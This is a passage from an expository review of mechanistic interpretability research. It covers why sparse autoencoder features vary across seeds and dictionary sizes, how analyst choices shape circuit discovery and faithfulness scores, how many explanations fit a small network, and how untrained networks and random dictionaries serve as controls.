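Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took far more features than it had dimensions. On the manifold of years, some features represented the decade, while others were active every ten years and so represented the last digit. For the days of the week, TopK dictionaries tended to separate activations by angle, while L1 dictionaries tended to separate the same activations by flat cuts. Yet moving an activation along a manifold, for example from Wednesday towards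 Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the manifold itself affects behaviour.

This could explain seed dependence, because if several sets of features can cover the same manifold equally well, training with different seeds can be expected to produce different sets. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the manifolds from the features by grouping those that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They found known groups for temperature and colour, and a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

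### Dictionaries that agree with each other

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train dictionaries, and better training can reduce it. In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature activations in one step. On artificial data, they kept a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and optimized the activations separately for each input, which raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98.

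Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) drops the encoder and optimizes the activations for each input throughout training. It then readjusts the strengths of the active features without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. It also penalizes features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

Across four small vision and language models, matched ConSDL features from different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had a mean correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six earlier methods, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best earlier method on each measure. The main improvement is therefore in the consistency of the activations rather than the features. ConSDL takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

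Even if every seed produced the same features at a given dictionary size, an analyst would still have to choose the size, and so how finely to divide the activations. In a small ConSDL dictionary for the vision model CLIP, one feature responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, with more features active per image, six features resembled it and responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies.

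Consistency scores can also be high because a dictionary contains many near-duplicate features. On CLIP, a version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar features had a cosine similarity of 0.85 across seeds, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features in the version without the penalty were near-duplicates, while the full method had almost none.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. The stability is partly a result of choosing features for it, but that selection does not explain the good reconstruction, which shows that the dictionary does not need most of the unstable features. Further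 training made some features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

Older designs can be stable too. A ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty and about 62 active features per input had 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for a TopK dictionary with 64 active features. But the ReLU dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

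### Useful without being unique

Another response is to stop expecting a single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different dictionary seeds had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localized the features' causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks. This is weaker agreement, because two dictionaries can have equally localized effects while dividing the activations differently.

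Whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace that contains the character count and found a large effect only where the next token was a line break. That result does not depend on how many features divide the curve, but the claim that the model has ten counting features does, as does any claim about what a single feature leaves out.

Claims that a network lacks a feature depend on the dictionary most of all. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. About a third of the features in each of their nine Pythia dictionaries were missing from all the others. Finding no feature for lying in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network does not represent lying, since a different seed or a larger dictionary might have produced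 one.

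## Circuits and the choices that define them

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Unlike a feature dictionary, which only lists parts, a circuit includes the connections between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V contains the components and E the connections. A circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, and should be the smallest that performs the task.

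To test a candidate circuit, an analyst disables (ablates) everything outside it and checks whether the network still behaves as before. If it does, the circuit is called faithful. The definition leaves at least five choices to the analyst.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Unit | Attention heads, feedforward layers, single neurons, dictionary features |
| Inputs | One prompt, many prompts with the same template, several templates |
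| Replacement for a removed part | Zero, its average activation, its activation on another input |
| Score | Difference between two answers' logits (the model's raw scores for each next word) or probabilities, share of matching answers |
| Cut-off | A minimum score, a fixed number of parts, a maximum loss |

### Moving the cut-off

A hypothetical network has an input X, three attention heads A, B and C, and an output Y. An analyst ablates each connection in turn and scores it by how much the output changes. The scores are 0.90 for X→A, 0.85 for A→Y, 0.52 for X→B, 0.48 for B→Y, 0.33 for C→Y, 0.31 for A→C and 0.29 for B→C.

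| Cut-off | Connections in the circuit | What the circuit seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | X→A, A→Y | A does all the work |
| 0.4 | The same, plus X→B and B→Y | A and B work in parallel |
| 0.3 | The same, plus A→C and C→Y | C processes A's output |
| 0.25 | The same, plus B→C | C combines A and B |

At 0.5, X→B passes the cut-off but no connection out of B does, so the analyst drops X→B. The scores are the same in every row, but C goes from processing one head to combining two because the lower cut-off includes a connection with a score of 0.29. Small errors in the scores can also change the circuit. If another batch of prompts gave B→Y a score of 0.51, the circuit at a cut-off of 0.5 would grow from two connections to four. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap, divides the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit, which here would give 2/4,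 or 0.5.

The way ties are broken can matter even more. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero, and picked the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. Many heads had the same number of connections. On proofs that both models solved, the two sets of heads had an overlap of 0.666 when ties were broken by taking heads in numerical order, but 0.028 when they were broken at random, so most of the apparent agreement had come from the numbering of the heads. Other conclusions held up better, such as which training conditions produced larger circuits.

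### What replaces a removed part

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested several published circuits, including the best-known one, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. That circuit performs indirect object identification, the task of naming the recipient, which Sutter and colleagues also used. The original test replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names.

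Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of only at those specified in the circuit, lowered the score. Replacing a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, instead of with its average activation, also lowered the score.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 87.5% and 500%, gives 294%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

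Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider these extreme scores mostly harmless. They tend to occur where the full model's difference is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies a small gap. For one prompt, the circuit's relative error was 0.267 with 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. A single prompt's score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a circuit lacks something important.

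The choice of replacement activation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a transformer compiled from a short program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One connection carries information that the program uses only to tell positions apart. If an analyst replaces this connection's activation with one from another input of the same length, nothing changes because the positions are the same, and the connection is outside the circuit. If the analyst uses zeros instead, the position information is lost, and the connection belongs in the circuit.

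An earlier study had tested three discovery algorithms that used the first kind of replacement against an answer key based on the second, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The two circuits differ because working out the position counts as part of the task in one but is assumed in the other. Once the analyst has chosen between these definitions of the task, this network determines the circuit.

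### Variation between samples and templates

Discovery methods usually average each connection's score over many prompts before applying the cut-off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the results are. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean. Most researchers use faster approximations based on gradients, and for these the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and extracted a circuit each time, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks.

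Changing the settings could have a larger effect. When the task was to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a version of Llama 3.2. The circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), although each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. On the other two tasks, the circuits for this model disagreed with it on 69% to 82% of prompts, so some of the instability is among circuits that explain little of its behavior.

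Instability can come from noise in the scores, so it does not prove that several circuits are equally correct. More data or better estimates would reduce noise, but a lack of identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation by using a better approximation, which suggests that some of it was noise. Their circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more, and were no less faithful.

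Differences in wording are harder to remove. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts for the other two tasks. The results may be compatible, because averaging over a mixture of templates can give a stable circuit that the network doesn't use for any single template. If Wu and colleagues are right, the network handles the templates differently, and the analyst imposes the assumption that they are one task.

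### Listing every explanation of a small network

In a sufficiently small network, an analyst can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this to test identifiability. They trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two ways:

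1. **Circuit first.** Run every subgraph on its own and keep those that always give the right answer. Then choose a threshold for each unit that turns its activations into 0s and 1s, and label the unit with a logic gate such as AND or OR. The labels must meet a condition like closure: the gate, applied to the thresholded inputs, always gives the unit's thresholded output.
2. **Algorithm first.** Write XOR as a formula with intermediate steps and look for groups of units that correspond to those steps. Keep the mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy and discard redundant ones, which leaves the minimal mappings.

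The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second tested two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including at least one for each formula.

Their appendix helps explain these numbers by listing all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. One unit's activation has three levels, lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. A threshold between the lower two levels makes the unit a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, while a threshold between the upper two makes it a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when neither is. The choice exists because the method allows only two values per unit. With three values, the unit would record how many inputs are 1.

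Other readings differ only in situations that never arise. If p and q are the two units just before the output, the output unit can be read as "not p" or "q and not p". These gates disagree only when p and q are both 0, which no input to the network produces. Across the four possible inputs, the 24 readings assign only six different sets of values to the units. The total of 45,543 therefore probably overstates the disagreement, but even this one circuit has six readings that differ on actual inputs.

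As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

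Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare units. The number fell as the tasks increased from one to four and did not change significantly after that. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per network from 107,000 to 285,000.

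Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone and B alone are both perfect circuits of the same size. Intervening on single units does identify one circuit, because only the circuit with both units matches the full network under every such intervention. If the input is 1 and we set A to 0, for example, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. However, an analyst who scored each unit by how much removing it changed the output would give both a score of zero and discard them.

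### From toy networks to language models

Enumeration proves that several explanations can match a network's behaviour perfectly, even under interventions, but it does not show how many explanations a large model has. A larger network has more subgraphs, but a language model also uses the same components for far more tasks, and extra tasks reduced the number of explanations in the toy networks.

Méloux and colleagues moved towards larger models by training a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had only ten units in total (three, three, three and one), so the experiment increased the complexity of the data more than the size of the circuits.

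In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the language model GPT-2 for a subgraph that could identify indirect objects with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both solved the task perfectly. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is low but about twice what chance would give.

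Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation. Their experiment is strong evidence that more than one subgraph is sufficient for the task, but weaker evidence that the intact network uses each of them. When they removed only the first subgraph, accuracy fell to 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the second subgraph remained. The second subgraph can do the task alone, but it did not do so alongside the rest of the network. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the search had rewarded subgraphs whose removal hurt performance.

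Other studies report conflicting results on how much the alternatives differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally distinct circuits implement the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), varying defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the problem may vary between inputs as well as between networks.

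Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help predict and control a network, so it does not matter if several explanations do. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison is too generous to circuits, because two circuits may agree only on the inputs someone has tested. Control can also fail on new inputs. In one case, Wu and colleagues changed a circuit taken from one sentence in order to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs in another sentence. The pragmatic reply works for someone who tests an intervention on the kinds of input where it will be used. It is less help to someone who deletes a circuit to remove an ability, because another part of the network may be able to provide that ability.

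### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds circuits from dictionary features instead of heads or neurons. Its attribution graphs describe a replacement model, in which a second network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feedforward layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the vector it was given. "Cross-layer" means a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones.

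The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the method corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. It fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original model and adds error nodes, which hold the difference between each feedforward layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction. Once attention and a few scaling factors are fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is linear, so a single number can describe each connection. The analyst then removes the weakest nodes and connections, which requires another cut-off.

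By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and it would still do so if the features supplied 1 and the error node supplied 9. Error nodes have connections leading out but none leading in, because the graph does not explain where their contents come from. To judge how well the graph describes the original model, it is better to check how much of the output depends on error nodes and whether changing a feature in the original model has the effect the graph predicts.

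A second gap is that the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single connection. The graph also depends on the dictionary of learned features. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built on such features may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's own mechanisms.

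### Training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of describing it. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a set standard while all other components were held at their average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

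One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a cut-off would remove little.

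Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than faithfulness alone, because the analysts had not fitted the circuit to those failures. The size of an activation matters even in this sparse network, because it stores the nesting depth.

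In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without first choosing a task. They removed a weight, had a language model describe the text where this changed the predictions, and tested the description on new text. The descriptions held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. In the worst dense model, 12% of the weights had seemed interpretable on the text used to write the descriptions, so nearly all of those descriptions fit only that sample.

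Wu and colleagues found that Gao's sparsely trained models still used different circuits for the same task when the template's wording changed. These circuits overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The models may therefore just have been reusing a smaller set of parts.

It is also unclear how much sparse models reveal about dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. But Sheng and Fu trained their dense and sparse models without such maps, and found that the main groups of connections in the two models' circuits overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 expected by chance. A circuit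 can therefore accurately describe a sparse model and still be weak evidence about a dense model that does the same task.

The other obstacle is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more than dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

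Removing weights from a finished model takes less computation, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that it did not simplify the circuits of two vision transformers, perhaps because dense training had already organized the computation. Draye and colleagues instead continued training existing models with a penalty on attention between words. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its prediction loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

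## Controls with untrained networks and random dictionaries

Sheng and Fu could dismiss the small overlap between circuits in dense and sparse transformers because they had worked out how much overlap to expect by chance. A random control gives the same kind of baseline for a whole method of description. The analyst repeats the extraction on a network with random weights, or keeps the trained network and holds part of the dictionary at random values, and compares the results.

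Suppose a method scores 0.90 on a trained network and 0.87 on an untrained one. The 0.90 is poor evidence that training produced what the method describes, because the method scores nearly as high without any training. The trained network may still have learned a great deal, since two networks can get the same score with quite different features. The similar scores also don't show that the observer imposed the structure, because an untrained network's weights can sort its inputs in a way that any analyst would find.

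### Clusters before training

In an early demonstration of learned states, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1988) trained a recurrent network to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton used in psychological experiments on implicit learning. The hidden states formed clusters that seemed to reflect the grammar. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, disputed that training had produced them. He ran the grammar's strings of up to eight letters through a network with two hidden units and random weights, and found that the hidden states clustered by the last two letters. An X can lead to either of two states in the Reber automaton, for example, and the letter before it determines which. Because the last two letters always determine the automaton's state, the clusters matched the grammar even though the network was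 untrained.

A single hidden unit can show where such clusters come from. Let h' = 0.4h + 0.6x, where x is −1 or 1 and h starts between −1 and 1. After an input of 1, h lies between 0.2 and 1. If the previous input was also 1, h was already in that range and now lies between 0.68 and 1. If the previous input was −1, h now lies between 0.2 and 0.52. After an input of −1, the corresponding ranges are the same with the signs reversed.

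| Last two inputs | Hidden states | Next cell after −1 | Next cell after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1 to −0.68 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 1, −1 | −0.52 to −0.2 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| −1, 1 | 0.2 to 0.52 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.68 to 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

These four cells satisfy closure, and moving a boundary within a gap changes nothing, so this network has discrete states by the tests that separated the latch from the averager. The states are a real property of its weights, but they record only the last two inputs, and nobody trained the network to record them. An analyst could equally well use the last three inputs, which give eight cells, or the last ten, so the number of states is the analyst's choice until someone specifies an output.

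The averager has the same form, with 0.9 in place of 0.4 and 0.1 in place of 0.6. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, describes prediction machines built on this kind of update, h' = ρh + (1 − ρ)x, with ρ between 0 and 1. The states after 1 and after −1 stay apart only if ρ is below 1/2, which is why the averager has no gaps. When ρ is below 1/2, the splitting repeats at every scale, so the hidden states fall on a fractal. A fractal in the activations is therefore not, by itself, evidence of learning. The Mess3 result was stronger evidence because the activations matched the particular fractal that came from the source's true probabilities.

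The argument also works for many units. Suppose every input symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden states to at most C times what it was, with C below 1. If two histories end in the same r symbols, their hidden states are at most C^r · D apart, where D is the greatest distance between any two points in the state space. In the example, C is 0.4 and D is 2, so ten shared symbols bring any two hidden states within about 0.0002 of each other. A network of sigmoid units shrinks distances in this way when its weights are small, as they usually are at the start of training.

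### How well an untrained network predicts

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004), Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how much this sorting can achieve. They ran a training sequence through a network with 16 recurrent units, divided the hidden states into as many as 300 cells with k-means, and counted which symbol followed each cell. The resulting model uses the network's hidden states as its memory, but takes its probabilities from these counts instead of the network's output layer.

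One test sequence consisted of changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4. The score is the average surprise per symbol, scaled so that perfect prediction scores 0 and assigning equal probability to all four symbols scores 1. The Markov models in the last column predict from recent symbols alone, using a longer context where that seems to improve prediction.

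| Sequence | Machine from untrained network | Machine from trained network | Best Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Nested strings | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The machine from the untrained network achieved 97% of the trained one's improvement over guessing all symbols with equal probability on the laser data, and 65% on the nested strings. Someone who extracted a machine only after training would have credited the network with learning the laser's dynamics, although most of the predictive power came from sorting by recent symbols. Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with untrained "null" models.

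They disagree with Kolen, who treated the clusters as a by-product that reveals nothing about how a network processes information. They consider the clusters meaningful because recent symbols often predict the next one. Both can be right about the network, since the clusters are useful even though training did not create them. Herbert Jaeger's echo state machines rely on this by leaving the recurrent weights random and training only the output.

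A bias towards recent symbols completely explains the Reber clusters, but it cannot explain a parity machine that works for strings of any length. Two strings can share their last 50 symbols and still differ in parity, and an untrained network with this bias would give them almost identical hidden states. Such a network also could not hold its last nonzero input through an arbitrarily long run of zeros, as the latch does.

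### Dictionaries for random transformers

Transformers have no repeated update that shrinks differences between histories, but random ones still give a sparse autoencoder plenty to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomized versions:

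- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a model with redrawn weights that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens (words or parts of words).

In another control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

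To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from examples, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions. But in the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower, which fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

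The features of the randomized and trained models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. This spread increased with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties of the text. Features in the randomized models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and check, so it can score well even if the network only distinguishes between tokens.

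Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with Pythia-1B and found clearer differences. They trained probes to classify texts by properties such as language, topic and sentiment. Probes that used the model's activations without a dictionary were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one. When a probe could use only a few dictionary features, those from the trained model did significantly better, while those from the random model did no better than individual entries of the activation vector. Description scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

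The 84% on the untrained network is as informative as the ten-point gap. If a probe can recognize a text's topic from a network that has learned nothing, much of its success on the trained network must come from information already in the words.

Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, favoured the random model. It removes the features most relevant to one class, such as biographies of dentists, and tests whether the probe for that class becomes less accurate while the others do not. Karvonen and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, because the measure is designed to compare dictionaries for the same model and the random model's probes were less accurate to begin with. The warning would apply equally if the trained model had scored higher.

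### Random parts inside a dictionary

Another way to run the control is to leave the language model alone and randomize the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 features. They tested three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
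- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature responds to a random direction in the activations, and training can adjust only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.

The results below are for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active features per input. Probing accuracy uses the single most relevant feature for each concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Its score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving everything else.

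| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the restricted dictionaries score 0.87 on interpretability, judged from automatic descriptions, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and they match the trained ones on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and probing (0.69 against 0.72). Each figure is for the restricted version that did best on that measure, which was the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing and the frozen decoder for probing. No single version therefore matches the trained dictionary on everything. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained dictionary's advantage was statistically significant in all 30 for variance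 explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail on the target and preserve everything else. Relative to this baseline, the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the trained dictionary's advantage, and the frozen encoder kept about two-thirds. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, trained and restricted dictionaries all scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so probably none of them could edit much.

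The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest competitor but also the least random, because its vectors can move within a set range of their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has less than a 1 in 10^315 chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point, and conclude that this dictionary succeeds without finding meaningful directions. But a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in another direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature that reaches 0.6 with a useful direction has learned a lot. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a component of 0.31, and the editing score at that limit was still 0.68. It fell to 0.55 or 0.56 only when the directions could not move at all.

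A feature's description depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both frozen-decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairer control for interpretability. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, but that is still surprisingly many for random activation patterns, and it shows that a few well-described features prove little. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance, which also helps explain the good probing scores.

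Ordinary dictionaries may stay close to their random starting points too. In one run, most directions had barely moved after 5% of training, but variance explained had already reached 0.80, and it finished at 0.86. If many directions never move far, that would help explain why different seeds give different features.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. The dictionaries had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was above 0.8.

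| Frequency of planted features | Architecture | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.67 | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| All equal | TopK | Also high | 99.9% |
| Very unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 0.71 | 7% to 9% |
| Very unequal | TopK | About 0.71 | 43% |

In the unequal case, which is more like real text, the dictionaries recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The low percentages are less surprising given that, at the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore did much better than 43% suggests. All four architectures scored about the same on variance explained, so that measure did not reveal the difference in recovery.

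The TopK exception shows that recovery is possible, at least with independent features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also suggest that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data, because restricted TopK dictionaries remained competitive on Gemma's activations. That inference is weak because, by their own argument, the scores used on Gemma cannot show whether a dictionary has recovered the true features. Similar scores therefore cannot show that TopK failed to recover them. TopK also came first on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

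### Separating the data from the computation

Heap and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because a random network still passes on real structure from its input. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The feature directions change, but the same few features are active with the same strengths, so a good dictionary should find them. In small experiments, random networks with ReLU units also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in transformers.

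If this reply is right, a dictionary for a random transformer describes real structure in the text, but not anything the model has learned to do with the text. An analyst can find out which of these a trained model's dictionary describes by removing one possible source of structure at a time.

| Control | What it removes | Where the structure could come from if the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
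| Redraw all weights | Everything learned except the scale of the weights | The text, the architecture or the method |
| Redraw all weights except the embeddings | What later layers learned | The embeddings, or any source in the row above |
| Give every token fresh noise | The identity of tokens | The weights or the method |
| Shuffle the tokens | Their order | Individual tokens |
| Give a probe random labels | The meaning of the labels | The probe's ability to memorize |

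Using several randomization schemes as controls is better than using one. On some measures, Heap's redrawn models resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did, probably because redrawing preserved the scale of the trained weights. An analyst who used only the initial weights as a control might have attributed an effect of weight scale to learning.

Shuffling the laser sequence before building a prediction machine would not stop clusters from forming, because the untrained network's dynamics sort any sequence by its recent symbols. But shuffling would remove the order that makes the clusters predictive. Every cluster would have roughly the same probabilities for the next symbol, so the machine would predict no better than overall symbol frequencies allow.

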